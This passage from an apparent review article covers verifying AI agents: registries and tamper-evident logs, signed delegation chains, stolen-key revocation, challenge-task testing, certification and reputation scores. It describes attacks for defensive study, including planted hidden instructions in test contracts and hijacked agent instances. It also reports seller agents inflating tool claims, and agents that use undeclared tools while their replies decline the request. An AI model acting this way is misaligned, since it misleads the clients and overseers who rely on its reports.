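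Next, the authority enters the registration in a public log designed so that nobody can alter or remove an entry unnoticed. The log's software computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of every entry. It hashes these fingerprints in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one value remains, the root, which the log's operator signs. With eight entries, a client can confirm that entry 3 is in the log if it receives three other hashes: the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The client computes

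*h*₃₄ = H(*h*₃, *h*₄)

*h*₁₂₃₄ = H(*h*₁₂, *h*₃₄)

root = H(*h*₁₂₃₄, *h*₅₆₇₈)

and compares the result with the signed root. If anyone had changed entry 3, the two would differ. A log of *n* entries requires log₂ *n* hashes, rounded up, so a billion entries require only 30, which take up less than a kilobyte. Someone who stole the log's signing key could still sign a false root. Courtney and colleagues therefore propose also publishing the roots on an independent ledger that the log's operator cannot rewrite.

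When the planning agent connects as a client, it chooses how much to check. The lowest tier, Bronze, is the certificate check that web browsers make. Silver also compares the certificate with a fingerprint in the domain's DNS records, which counts only if the domain's owner signs those records. Gold also checks the log. If the client cannot reach the log, it falls back to Silver and records the downgrade. An attacker who blocks access to the log therefore faces an easier check, unless the client refuses to continue. The tiers describe what the client checked, not how good the agent is, so two clients can reach different tiers with the same agent. The review agent can also check the planning agent, which presents its own identity certificate.

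A registration ends when the provider requests it or the authority finds that someone else has taken control of the domain. The authority records the revocation in the log, the certificate issuer revokes the agent's identity certificate, and the provider deletes the DNS records. Outside monitors can also report that an agent's live records no longer match the log. The authority may act on these reports only after several monitors agree and it has confirmed the evidence itself. Its first step is a reversible suppression, which search services use to drop the agent from their results. These precautions slow removal, but without them a company could use false reports to put a competitor out of business.

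Courtney and colleagues motivate the design with the example of an agent that is about to pay a supplier 50,000 dollars. A fraudster has set up a look-alike domain with a valid certificate, and the agent cannot tell it from the supplier's. The minimum ANS registration would not prevent this, because the fraudster controls the look-alike domain and could register it and pass every check up to Gold. The draft offers two optional remedies, a Legal Entity Identifier (an international code for organisations) or a certificate that names the organisation. Without either, only clients that already know the right domain can detect an impostor, and the service deters fraud only to the extent that victims can trace the domain's owner.

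The version number has a similar weakness, because it records what the provider declared. A provider that swaps in a different model without declaring it keeps its valid certificate. Courtney and colleagues leave it to future work to prove what software is actually running.

The specification is still an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force with no standing as a standard, and this version expires on 15 October 2026. The project's home page, Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, describes the published specifications as "drafts under active development". The unfinished parts include cooperation between several registration authorities, formats for claims such as security audits, and rules on fees, disputed names and control of the root certificates. The project already offers working software for the authority, the log and the client's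 checks, and GoDaddy's *Discover Verified* presents the company's own registry as an implementation of ANS. The Linux Foundation, which houses many open-source projects, has announced plans to launch the service with support from the internet company Cloudflare.

### Who has to be honest

A client that relies on a registry has to trust the people who run it. They could admit an impostor, exclude an honest agent or leave a competitor out of search results. Registry designs differ in who can do each of these.

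In ANS, a corrupt registration authority could certify an agent for a domain whose owner never asked for it. The log would not prevent this, but it would keep the false entry and record which of the authority's systems made it, so auditors could find whatever else that system had registered. Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that the protection fails if the authority and the log's operator collude, and one company may run both. The independent ledger is their main safeguard. Search is less of a problem, because anyone can build an index from the published registrations, and a client can compare several indexes.

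*A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a hierarchy modelled on DNS. A Root at the top keeps the list of approved registries. Each registry checks agents and names them under its own suffix, so an agent from abc.com that registers under atiagent.cn becomes abc.com.atiagent.cn. Resolvers copy the registries' records and answer searches such as "review a contract in German".

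This design relies on the Root to judge honestly which registries deserve approval. If a registry becomes untrustworthy, the Root announces its removal and resolvers stop relying on it. That could remove thousands of fraudulent agents in one step, along with any honest agents registered there. Clients must also trust resolvers, because a client can verify the agents that a resolver returns but cannot use signatures to find out which ones it left out. The prototype handled more than 19,000 registrations and 29,000 searches a second, which suggests that the hierarchy could work at scale but provides no evidence about its operators' honesty.

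Xu (2026), in *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper*, divides these powers further. A governance body, which can be a committee with a voting threshold, records on a blockchain which registrars and search services may operate. Each registrar or search service then also needs a valid credential from the Root, so both the governance body and the Root must approve it. Registrars check an applicant's evidence but do not make the final decision. Search services may list agents only in approved fields, so one approved for manufacturing could not automatically list medical agents. Registries under another blockchain standard, ERC-8004, also collect clients' feedback on agents.

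The Root still has a lot of power in OpenAgenet. It decides which versions of agents' identities to accept, and it controls the vocabulary of labels that registrars and search services use. A valid agent may be hard to find if its label is unsuitable. OpenAgenet has a public pilot, but formally dividing powers does not ensure that the people who hold them are independent of each other.

Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) worry more in *InterSAGE* about what happens after a single registrar has vouched for an agent. Their identity card has separate signatures for the developer, the software package, the operator and the setting in which the agent runs. An attacker who breaks into the operator's systems could not claim a different developer or substitute another package, because the other signatures would no longer match. Skills also need signatures from whoever distributes them, so a client can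 check where a skill came from, but not whether the agent performs it well.

In InterSAGE, each agent also signs a record of its actions with a key protected by the kernel, the core of the machine's software. The scheme therefore needs no shared blockchain, but clients have to trust a kernel that often runs on a computer the other party controls. An operator that could tamper with the kernel could presumably make it sign a false history. Zou and colleagues present InterSAGE as a positioning paper and leave detailed proofs and performance tests to later work.

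### Checking the chain behind a request

Registration covers the agent at the other end of a connection, but the request may have started several agents earlier. When the review agent sends a clause to the translation agent, the translation provider may want evidence that the company's planning agent began the task. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, find no deployed standard for verifying a delegation chain with more than one step.

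In *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Liu and Yu (2026) propose signed records for this purpose. The records complement the shrinking tokens that limit what each agent in a chain may do. The organisation that hosts an agent, which they call its deployer, holds the signing key, and the agent cannot use it. For each output, the deployer's software signs a hash of the exact text released, so nobody can later substitute a different review. A second kind of record shows who delegated to whom.

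In the simplest version, each delegation record contains a hash of the previous one. The translation provider checks each deployer's signature against a list of keys it trusts and recomputes the hashes. If someone removes the review agent's record, the hash in the next record no longer matches the record before it. Each record also states its position in the chain, so the provider can detect when the first records are missing. An expiry time and a one-time number help the provider reject old records that someone sends again.

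In this version, only the receiving side of each delegation signs the link. A thief with the review provider's key could therefore write a new record that names any company's visible record as its parent, and every hash and signature would be correct. Liu and Yu compare this version with a design in which both deployers sign each link between organisations. The thief would then also need the company's signature.

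In a test of a small working system with A2A and MCP connections, all 30 tasks with jointly signed records passed the checks, and the verifier rejected a link that had only the receiving side's signature. The records raised the average time per task from 771 to 813 milliseconds, about 5 per cent. Speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle, although the task was small and a separate cloud test left out the overhead of encrypted connections.

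Joint signatures cannot reveal collusion between two deployers. Suppose the review provider secretly owns a second company with no assets. After missing a costly clause, it could have both companies sign a record that the second one did the review, and the chain would look valid. A thief with both keys could forge the same record. The scheme also depends on someone controlling which deployers enter the list of trusted keys. Liu and Yu state that it does not protect an open network where attackers can register themselves.

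Signed records also do not show whether a request was wise or a result correct. If a hidden instruction makes the planning agent delegate a harmful task, the company's software may still sign the delegation. Liu and Yu present the records as evidence for investigators after an incident and do not claim that the records prevent incidents.

### How long a stolen key keeps working

A thief with an agent's private key can pass as that agent until its peers learn of the theft. Suppose a thief copies the key behind the review agent's identity certificate at 09:00, perhaps through a tampered copy of the registration software, a risk that Courtney and colleagues list. Each of the provider's 100 clients has an agent that hands over contracts when the review agent requests them. To avoid attention, the thief requests only one contract an hour from each client.

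The provider notices the theft at 15:00, when the thief already has 600 contracts. ANS monitors would probably not have detected it, because they compare the agent's DNS records and published card with the log, and the theft changed neither. The provider asks the authority to revoke the certificate. The draft's target is for the revocation to appear in the issuer's status service within five minutes, so suppose it appears at 15:05. The effect of the revocation then depends on the clients.

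| Clients | How they check for revocation | When the thief loses access | Contracts lost after 15:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | At every connection | 15:05 | 5 |
| 30 | From a saved copy, renewed hourly | 15:35 on average | About 18 |
| 10 | Never | When the certificate expires | 180 by 09:00 the next day |

Publishing the revocation instantly would save only seven or eight contracts. Noticing the theft an hour earlier would save 90, one for each client that checks. Getting the ten clients that don't check to do so would save nearly all of the 180. Those ten could otherwise keep losing contracts for a long time, because the sample registration in the ANS draft lasts seven months.

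ANS lets an agent attach a receipt from the log to its published card, so a client can check the registration without contacting the log. But the receipt proves only that the registration was once entered, so the client also has to ask for the agent's current status. Removing an agent from search results does not protect clients that have saved its address. Revocation is slower in Liu and Yu's prototype, where each verifier keeps its own list of trusted keys and has to cancel a stolen key itself.

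Short-lived credentials can also limit the damage. If the provider replaced its key every hour and old certificates expired at the same time, a thief who copied one key could take at most 100 contracts, even if nobody noticed and no client checked for revocation. Otsuka and colleagues consider SPIFFE, a standard that issues such credentials to running programs, the most mature option for authentication. Short-lived credentials would not help if the thief still had access to the provider's machine and could copy each new key.

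### What a credential leaves unknown

Otsuka and colleagues argue that even if the key is safe, the registry is honest and every peer checks it, a client would still learn less from an agent's identity than from a person's. A passport works because its holder keeps the same body for life and the holder's past helps predict how that person will behave. An agent has no such permanent body, and its past is less useful for predicting its behavior.

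A credential that establishes what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do, because the same model can produce different outputs from the same input. Changing the agent's instructions after registration can also alter its behaviour. An operator can run many copies of a model at once, and unless an identity is tied to particular hardware, nothing ensures that only one copy uses it. By default, an agent may also keep no memory between sessions, so a review agent that makes a mistake on Monday may have no record of it on Tuesday.

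Revocation is harder to target when many copies of an agent share one registration. Suppose the review provider runs 1,000 instances under one registered version and a hidden instruction hijacks one of them. Revoking the version's certificate would stop the hijacked instance, but also the 999 healthy ones. Chan and colleagues propose giving each instance its own ID, which would make it possible to stop only the hijacked one, but somebody would first have to work out which one it was.

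Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, add that a dishonest operator can register an agent, build up a good reputation and then secretly replace the model, or flood a market with clones that each have a valid identity. They propose comparing a running agent's behaviour with a profile of how the registered model should behave. But an honest agent's output also varies, so the test has to tolerate some deviation, and a careful attacker could try to stay within that margin.

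Their other proposal is to tie each agent's actions to a responsible human through an authorisation that expires. Chan and colleagues also want an agent's identity to lead to a person or corporation. This reply largely accepts the objection and relies on holding someone responsible for the agent instead of predicting its behaviour. An operator is still a single operator however many copies it makes, and a company can be liable for a mistake that its agent no longer remembers. Similarly, employers often have to answer for their employees' conduct, even though nobody can fully predict it.

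The reply deals well with copying and missing memory but less well with unpredictable behaviour, since a liable operator has a reason to test and restrict its agents yet may still fail to prevent a mistake. It also requires a legal system that can hold the operator to account. Otsuka and colleagues find that no jurisdiction has established a liability framework for autonomous agents, and that the EU's AI Act does not assign responsibility when a delegated agent exceeds its mandate. Existing contract law may cover some cases, and Chan and colleagues suggest that identity binding could help prove that an agent made a contract on its principal's behalf. But knowing which company to sue is of little use to a victim if the company has no assets or is in a country whose courts will not help.

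Many firms could not yet identify the agent responsible for an action or the person behind it. In a survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9 per cent of organisations treated agents as having their own identities, and 45.6 per cent ran them on shared access keys.

Knowing who is responsible is useful even when nobody intends to sue. If a thief has an honest review provider's key, a client that notices odd requests can call the provider. In the stolen-key example, a call at 14:00 would have saved 90 contracts.

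## Making outside agents earn trust through tests

Advocates of testing want clients to test an outside agent before relying on it, then give it only the kinds of work it handled well. They point out that other precautions can leave bad work undetected. A client may know exactly who operates a contract-review agent, but an honest provider with a verified name can still sell an agent that makes mistakes. Narrow permissions don't prevent this either, because any agent that may return a verdict can return a false one. A test measures the work itself and needs no court or regulator, so it is just as useful with a provider in a country where the client could never sue.

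### How careless providers drive out careful ones

Mittal (2026) makes the economic case for tests in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, also using a contract review as the example. A planning agent hires a second agent to summarise the clauses that set out who must cover whose losses. The second agent runs on a small, cheap model, and it returns fluent legal prose that mixes up the parties. Asking it beforehand how reliable it was would not have helped, because language models are poor judges of their own competence and providers have a strong incentive to exaggerate.

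In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how this kind of ignorance affects a market, with used cars as his example. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, which lowers the average value of the cars still for sale. Buyers then offer less, and owners of the next-best cars stop selling too.

In Mittal's illustration, a reliable provider gets 92 per cent of tasks right and an unreliable one 55 per cent. If half the providers are reliable, a client who cannot tell them apart expects 73.5 per cent of tasks to be done correctly and pays every provider on that basis. Advertising does not help, because unreliable providers would copy any convincing phrase on an agent card at no cost, and clients would soon stop believing it. A provider that pays for a better model and careful checking therefore earns no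 more than one that pays for neither. Its best option is to stop paying for them or leave the market, so quality falls towards 55 per cent. Neither A2A nor MCP gives providers a standard place to state how often a skill succeeds, what evidence supports the claim or when the claim lapses.

The paper is an analysis with no new measurements. Its simulation uses no language models and fixes each provider's reliability in advance, so, as Mittal acknowledges, it can only illustrate the proofs.

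*Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that comes closer to a real market. The researchers tested ten tools that retrieve data from Amazon and ten that retrieve data from Instagram, running each on 360 questions. On Amazon, the best tool answered 92 per cent of the questions and four tools answered none. Seller agents, told only to get their tool chosen more often, then rewrote its description over many rounds. Buyer agents chose from the descriptions alone. With each of the five models tested as sellers, the sellers claimed that their tools provided more and more, including data the tools seldom returned. In seven of the ten combinations of seller model and platform, the most capable tool lost at least ten percentage points of market share.

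The harm to buyers was much less consistent. Under four of the models, buyers moved to other capable tools and got about as many answers as before. Under Gemini 3.8 Flash, sellers copied each other until the descriptions no longer distinguished the tools, and buyers' success on Amazon fell from 89 per cent to about 30, close to the 28 per cent they would have got by choosing at random. So sellers do inflate claims they can make freely, but this does not always make buyers' success collapse. The experiment also hid prices, brand names and usage figures, which might have helped buyers, and its tools were fixed, so good sellers could not cut quality or leave. Testing the tools on a few questions with known answers would have been enough to expose the four useless ones.

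### When honest and dishonest providers separate

Mittal proposes a "Trust Layer" on top of the existing protocols. Providers would report how well an agent performs a skill instead of just claiming that it has the skill. For example, a provider might report that its agent summarises a type of clause correctly 91 per cent of the time on a named benchmark, and less often on texts longer than about 8,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). The claim would state the software version and expire after thirty days. A provider could invent these numbers too, so the most important part of the claim is a pointer to evidence that others can check. Clients would also test agents or rely on someone else's tests, and the network would keep a record of how past work turned out.

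Tests can separate good providers from bad ones if passing costs the bad ones more. Let *g* be the extra income a provider earns when clients think it reliable instead of unreliable. A reliable provider pays *c*ₕ to pass the test. An unreliable one pays *c*ₕ + *c*, because it has to rent a better model for the occasion, say, or have people do the tasks. The reliable provider takes the test if *c*ₕ ≤ *g*. The unreliable provider stays away if *c*ₕ + *c* > *g*. Honest and dishonest providers can therefore separate when

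*c*ₕ ≤ *g* and *c* > *g* − *c*ₕ.

If the test costs an honest provider nothing, this reduces to *c* > *g*, which means that keeping up a false claim must cost more than it brings in.

Suppose a reputation for reliability is worth 1,000 dollars a month and the monthly test costs a reliable provider 200 dollars. If an unreliable provider can pass the test for 700 dollars, it gains 300 by cheating. If passing costs it 1,100 dollars, it loses 100 and has no reason to try. The reliable provider gains 800 dollars either way. But if the test cost even a reliable provider 1,200 dollars, nobody would take it.

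How often providers must take the test also matters. If the unreliable provider pays 1,100 dollars once for a certificate that never expires, cheating becomes profitable in the second month. If certified agents command higher prices, as Tomašev and colleagues want, honest providers can more easily afford the test. But *g* and the temptation to cheat also rise, so a more valuable certificate needs a test that is harder to fake.

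The condition makes separation possible but does not guarantee it. Clients might ignore certificates, in which case no provider would pay for one, although Mittal argues on game-theoretic grounds that separation is more plausible. The model also requires that somebody can check the answers to tasks and that providers cannot return under a new name. Mittal concedes that if either requirement is not met, the lemons problem may have no solution at this level.

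### Setting tasks with known answers

The simplest test is a challenge task, one whose right answer the client already knows. A company could send the review agent old contracts that its own lawyers have reviewed, then compare the results. But old contracts are often confidential, and if clients reuse the same few, providers will eventually learn the answers.

Generating new tasks avoids both problems. In a design from *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), a program uses a random seed to choose people or things and their properties, builds a short puzzle from them, and sends out the puzzle while keeping the answer. *aCAPTCHA* (2026) publishes its whole procedure and relies only on a fresh challenge for every session. Both were designed to test whether the other party is an AI agent, so passing is not evidence of honesty or legal skill. But the technique would work for contracts too. A program could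 choose the parties, the liability cap and the notice period, then make clause 19 contradict clause 4. The company would know what a good review has to mention because its own program planted the contradiction.

The company can plant attacks in the same way. For example, it can hide an instruction in a test contract telling the reviewing agent to report no problems. If the agent then reports none, it may have obeyed the instruction.

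### How many clean results are enough

If an agent misbehaves in a fraction *p* of tasks, independently from one task to the next, it passes all *n* challenge tasks with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An agent that misbehaves in 5 per cent of tasks would pass all 20 tasks in a test with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent.

To show with 95 per cent confidence that an agent's failure rate is below 5 per cent, a tester needs 59 tasks with no failures. An agent that failed 5 per cent of the time would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing them all, since 59 is the smallest *n* for which 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 clean results. In general, showing that the rate is below *p* takes about 3/*p*. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, used the same reasoning to check their scanner for malicious skills, the packages of instructions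 and code that agents load to gain an ability. They read 140 randomly chosen skills that the scanner had judged harmless and found no threats. They concluded with 95 per cent confidence that at most about 2.1 per cent of the skills it judged harmless were threats.

The 95 per cent figure describes the test, not the agents that pass it. If every applicant misbehaves in 5 per cent of tasks, those that pass also misbehave in 5 per cent of tasks.

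At 20 dollars a review, 59 tasks cost 1,180 dollars and 2,995 cost 59,900. Demanding a long clean record also excludes good agents. An agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks on average would pass all 2,995 only 5 per cent of the time. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, it would have to fail no more than about once in 28,000 tasks. A tester can allow one mistake, but showing that the failure rate is below 5 per cent then takes 93 tasks instead of 59.

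The arithmetic applies only to the mix of tasks in the test. Suppose an agent always obeys hidden instructions, but only one contract in 1,000 contains any. A random sample of 59 real contracts has about a 6 per cent chance of including at least one of these. A tester who plants a hidden instruction will find the weakness on the first attempt. Testing deliberately for the failures that would do the most harm is therefore usually better than drawing a larger sample of ordinary work.

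In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) describe testing an agent that screens new customers for money laundering at a Vietnamese bank. They ran it in shadow mode, meaning the bank did not act on its decisions. The agent handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a badly configured rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. A short list of accented names would have revealed the fault immediately, which hundreds of unaccented names could not have done. The bank had good reason to look for such faults, because under Vietnamese law it would have been liable for the missed matches, not the software's vendor.

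### Sharing one test among many clients

If 100 clients each ran the 59 tasks, they would spend 118,000 dollars in total and all learn the same thing. A single assessor could run 2,995 tasks for about half that sum and give all 100 clients a much stronger result. Attestation lets clients share a result in this way. An outside assessor tests the agent once and signs the result, and the agent presents the signed statement to each new client.

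*AgentDID* (2026) includes a sample attestation that gives an agent's overall score on a named version of a benchmark, 0.785 out of 1, and separate scores for skills such as planning (0.82) and operating a computer system (0.68). The attestation also contains a link to the full report and a hash of the test data, which lets a client confirm that nobody has since swapped the data for an easier set. A client that needs a contract review would learn little from these scores, since none concerns legal work. A marketplace could do the testing itself, as *Agent Exchange* (2025) proposes, and then compare each agent's claims with the results its customers get.

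### Checking that an agent keeps to its declared abilities

A client may also want to know whether an agent does things its provider has not mentioned. Declarations are an unreliable guide to this. Pandey and colleagues examined 6,309 skills on two marketplaces. The standard format lets a skill's author list the tools the skill may use without asking, but only 770 of the skills had such a list, and 59 per cent of those lists left out something the skill could do. The authors were not necessarily hiding anything, because the format does not require a complete list. The instructions for the scanner used in the study are proprietary, so outsiders cannot fully check the figures.

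The software company Red Hat has built AgentTrust, an open-source program that compares agents' behaviour with what they declare on their agent cards. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) explains how the program uses a card to write three kinds of question. For an agent that looks up current weather, a question about the weather in Paris might be within its scope, and a request to schedule a meeting might be outside it. A question about how much snow Boston got last winter would be a near miss, because it is about weather but calls for historical records. A language model then scores each answer between 0 and 1 for how well the agent kept to its scope.

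If the tester can see the agent's internal log, AgentTrust also checks which tools the agent used. An agent that uses a declared tool on a question it should have refused loses half its score for that question. If it uses an undeclared tool even once, its trust score for the whole test falls to zero. An answer about today's weather in Tokyo scores zero if the agent relied on its model's training data instead of looking up the weather.

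The log matters most when an agent's reply doesn't match its actions. An agent may call a tool that its card does not mention and then politely decline the request, and a test that scored only the reply would rate it highly. But A2A hides a remote agent's tools from its clients, so a client testing a third-party agent normally sees only the reply. To check the agent's actions, the client would need the provider to share its logs or admit an assessor who can read them.

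Red Hat finds that violations cluster around near misses but publishes no figures, so it is hard to judge how well the program works. The program tests single exchanges, not long conversations, and Red Hat warns that the scoring model may share the agent's weaknesses or be misled by answers written to get a high score. Staying within scope also doesn't make an agent's work correct, since a review agent can read only the contract, use only its declared tools and still miss the liability clause.

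### Certificates with a scope and an expiry date

A test result is of little use to a client that does not know what the test covered, since an agent that does well on English supply contracts may do badly on German leases. Certification addresses this by specifying the standard, scope and period to which the assessor's findings are limited.

Tuan and Sanyal call the scope an operational envelope. It specifies the actions an agent may take, the subjects it may deal with, the rules it must never break, the regulations that apply and how independently it may act. In their example, a compliance agent at a financial firm may flag suspicious transactions and report them to the authorities, but it may not approve loans and must never tell customers about the reports.

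The assessor tests the agent within this envelope and issues a certificate recording the tests, results, verdict and date. A signature ties the certificate to the exact code, the model version and the version of the rulebook from which the assessor generated the tests. The certificate lapses if any of these changes, or after a set period. An agent that passes at least 95 per cent of its tests is approved. Between 80 and 95 per cent, it needs a person's approval before use, and below 80 per cent it is rejected. These thresholds are reliable only with enough tests. Each set of tests in the pilot study had 30 scenarios, and with that many, an agent that fails one task in ten would be approved about 18 per cent of the time.

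In the pilot, Tuan and Sanyal had language models write test scenarios for banking, insurance, financial technology and healthcare in the United States and Vietnam, then compared the scenarios with a checklist of 125 legal requirements. Their best set covered 48.3 per cent of the requirements, well short of the 95 per cent that certification is supposed to require. It did better than tests built around imaginary users (33.1 per cent), but not reliably better than tests written by a model that knew only the agent's role and industry. When they planted 25 faults in agents, the tests exposed 40 to 56 per cent of them, depending on which of three models had written the scenarios. No agent reached the 95 per cent pass mark.

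Even these figures may be too favorable. A language model judged the results, one author designed both the rulebook and the checklist, and Tuan founded the company whose platform the study evaluates. A certificate based on such tests would leave about half the rules unchecked, so a client would need to read the list of rules tested as well as the verdict.

### Opening access in stages

The company could extend trust gradually, starting the review agent on artificial contracts, moving it to small real ones and raising the size limit as clean results accumulate. Suppose it accepts an expected loss of up to 50 dollars per contract from the agent's mistakes. After each run of clean results, it finds the highest failure rate that it cannot yet rule out with 95 per cent confidence, and sets the new limit at 50 dollars divided by that rate.

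| Clean results in a row | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Largest loss to risk on one contract |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 360 dollars |
| 59 | 5% | 1,000 dollars |
| 299 | 1% | 5,000 dollars |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 50,000 dollars |

An agent needs about ten times as many clean results to be trusted with ten times the stake. Some of these can come from real work instead of artificial tasks. If the company's lawyers independently check a random selection of the agent's real reviews, each check adds to its record, and the agent does useful work in the meantime. Checks on real work are also harder for the agent to recognise as tests.

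Tuan and Sanyal define four levels of independence for agents, each requiring more tests and a higher pass mark than the one below. At the lowest level, an agent only makes suggestions and a person approves every action. At the second, it proposes a plan for a person to approve. At the third, it acts within set limits and refers doubtful cases to a person. At the highest, it acts alone and reports afterwards. Tomašev and colleagues would accept requests in high-stakes areas only from certified agents. Test results could also help set the trust level that Zhang and colleagues include in an agent's registry entry. Search services can use that level to drop untrusted agents before a client connects to them.

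*NirvanAI Behavioral Trust Protocol (NBTP)* (Pelto, 2026) sets out a full sequence of trust levels for agents. Like the ANS specification, it is an Internet-Draft with no official standing, and was due to expire on 6 October 2026. A new agent that passes an entry challenge starts on probation with a trust score of 0.5 out of 1, or 0.65 if a verified person stands behind it. To become trusted, it must pass three more challenges, send regular signals for at least two hours, obtain signed results from three independent scanning services and reach a score of 0.7. Scores fall over time unless the agent takes fresh tests, and they fall twice as fast during probation. An agent that goes silent for five minutes comes under suspicion.

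The continual decay deals sensibly with old evidence, but the ladder is short. An agent that misbehaves in 5 per cent of tasks would pass three challenges 86 per cent of the time. The scanners add evidence, though Pelto describes their output as an indicator of risk, not a verdict, and requires operators without a validated baseline for their measurements to say so. Such a ladder could keep out crude frauds and agents that barely work, but it would not justify handing over a contract worth 50,000 dollars.

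### Who checks the assessor

Critics of attestation object that a client that could not judge the review agent now has to judge the assessor, who may be careless or paid by the provider. Mittal acknowledges this risk, noting that attackers have compromised the authorities that issue websites' certificates. He proposes that the assessor publish a signed transcript instead of vouching for the agent. The transcript would identify the benchmark and the random seed, so that anyone could rerun the test. Public logs of every attestation would make it harder to hide a fabricated one.

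Random checks are likely to catch an assessor who fabricates many attestations. If clients and competitors re-run one attestation in twenty, chosen at random, an assessor who fabricates 20 has a 36 per cent chance of avoiding every check, and one who fabricates 59 has a chance below 5 per cent. But the checks cost money, and each client would rather someone else paid. Language models also give varying answers to the same question, so a second run will rarely match the first exactly. A few differences don't prove fabrication, but a report of 59 clean results would look suspicious if the second run produced nine failures.

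A test that others can repeat has to be public, so a provider can prepare its agent for it. The assessor can prevent this by publishing the program that generates the tasks but keeping the random seed secret until the agent has answered. The signed report must also name the agent's version, because if the model later changes, repeating the test could give a different result and make an honest assessor look dishonest.

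Clients can also consult several assessors, although assessors who run the same benchmark tend to miss the same bad agents. Over time, a client can compare each assessor's predictions with its own results and stop relying on assessors who regularly overrate agents. Mittal adds that assessors could post a bond, which a harmed client would receive if repeating the test showed that the results were inflated.

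If no assessor seems trustworthy, the client can go back to setting its own challenge tasks. Mittal considers this the main safeguard, since it means a corrupt assessor wastes clients' time and money but does not leave them defenceless. The fallback is weaker for a small firm that cannot afford 59 tests, let alone 2,995.

Mittal concedes that a provider and an assessor can still profit from collusion until clients have seen enough bad results. Mittal also concedes that re-running a test exposes invented results but not a biased choice of tests. An assessor could, for example, test the review agent only on short contracts with obvious mistakes and report every result truthfully. Some abilities are also hard to test repeatably. Anyone can check whether an agent found a planted contradiction between two clauses, but deciding whether a liability clause is unreasonably broad takes judgement, so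 the client must take the assessor's word or ask its own lawyers.

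## Judging agents by their record and their stake

Registries and tests give somebody the power to decide which agents may do business. Advocates of reputation would instead let any agent join the network. Clients would choose which agents to deal with based on how each had treated earlier clients and what its operator would lose by cheating.

The best argument for this approach is that real work produces evidence that would be too expensive for any assessor to collect. A review agent with 500 clients may handle more contracts in a week than the 2,995 tasks in one very demanding test, and they are the contracts its clients care about. A record also gives a provider a reason to keep doing good work after entry, because it risks its reputation on every job, whereas a provider that has passed a test can relax until the next one. A small developer with no company documents and no money for certification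 can start work at once, and there is no registrar to bribe. Agents can still observe how others treat them in an open network where, as Zhu and colleagues point out, they may have no identity provider, audit system or incentive rules in common.

### From ratings to scores

The simplest reputation score adds up ratings. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, give the example of the auction site eBay, where buyers and sellers rated each other after each deal and a member's reputation was the sum of its ratings over six months. In the same way, client *i* can score agent *j* by subtracting bad dealings from good ones:

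*s*ᵢⱼ = good(*i*, *j*) − bad(*i*, *j*)

A client that got nine good reviews and two bad ones from the same agent would give it a 7.

If a network simply adds these scores together, liars can raise each other's totals as high as they like. EigenTrust, which dates from 2003, was a response to file-sharing networks full of fake files. Each member first converts its scores into shares that add up to 1, counting negative scores as zero:

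*c*ᵢⱼ = max(*s*ᵢⱼ, 0) / Σₖ max(*s*ᵢₖ, 0)

A member can now give one agent more trust only by giving others less. Trust then passes along chains of vouching. If the planning agent gives half its trust to the review agent, and the review agent gives 40 per cent of its trust to a translation agent, the planning agent places 20 per cent of its trust (0.5 × 0.4) in a translator it has never used. Adding up the trust from all such chains, and then from longer and longer ones, eventually gives every member the same list of scores. In a simulated network of 1,000 members, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

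Chains of trust alone would not stop a group of frauds. Suppose a network has two honest members, A and B, and two frauds, D and E, which vouch only for each other. A gives all its trust to B. B gives 90 per cent to A and 10 per cent to D, which once did a job properly. Whenever trust passes through B, a tenth of it goes to the frauds and never returns, so they end up with all of it.

EigenTrust therefore sends a fixed share *a* of all trust back, in every round, to a few members chosen in advance, such as the network's founders:

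new *t*ⱼ = (1 − *a*) × Σᵢ *c*ᵢⱼ*t*ᵢ + *a* × *p*ⱼ

Here *t*ⱼ is member *j*'s overall score and *p*ⱼ is its share of the returned trust. If *a* is 0.2 and A is the only pre-trusted member, A ends up with 47 per cent of the trust, B with 38 and the two frauds with 15 between them. The frauds' total equals the trust that leaks to them in each round divided by *a*, or 0.030/0.2. That total would be the same if there were two thousand frauds instead of two, and zero if B had never vouched for D.

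Kamvar and colleagues simulated networks in which 40 per cent of members belonged to a malicious group. About 87 per cent of downloads were fake without EigenTrust's scores and about 10 per cent with them, and most of the remaining fakes came from honest members' mistakes. Anyone can join, but somebody has to choose which members are trusted from the start. Kamvar and colleagues call these pre-trusted members essential, and warn that the scores would suffer if any of them belonged to a malicious group.

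### The three registries of ERC-8004

ERC-8004 is a standard for keeping such records on AI agents. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed it in *ERC-8004* as an addition to A2A, which they said assumed that agents already trusted each other. It launched in January 2026 on the Ethereum blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly so that no single company can rewrite it. According to Biometric Update's *No trust required with 8004, a new Ethereum protocol for trustless agents*, people from the Ethereum Foundation, MetaMask, Coinbase and Google wrote the standard, and it leaves payments and pricing to others.

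*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the deployed version. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file, stored elsewhere, that lists the agent's services and addresses. The number is a transferable token, so an operator can sell an agent, presumably along with its ratings. A sale clears the agent's payment address, and the new owner has to set another.

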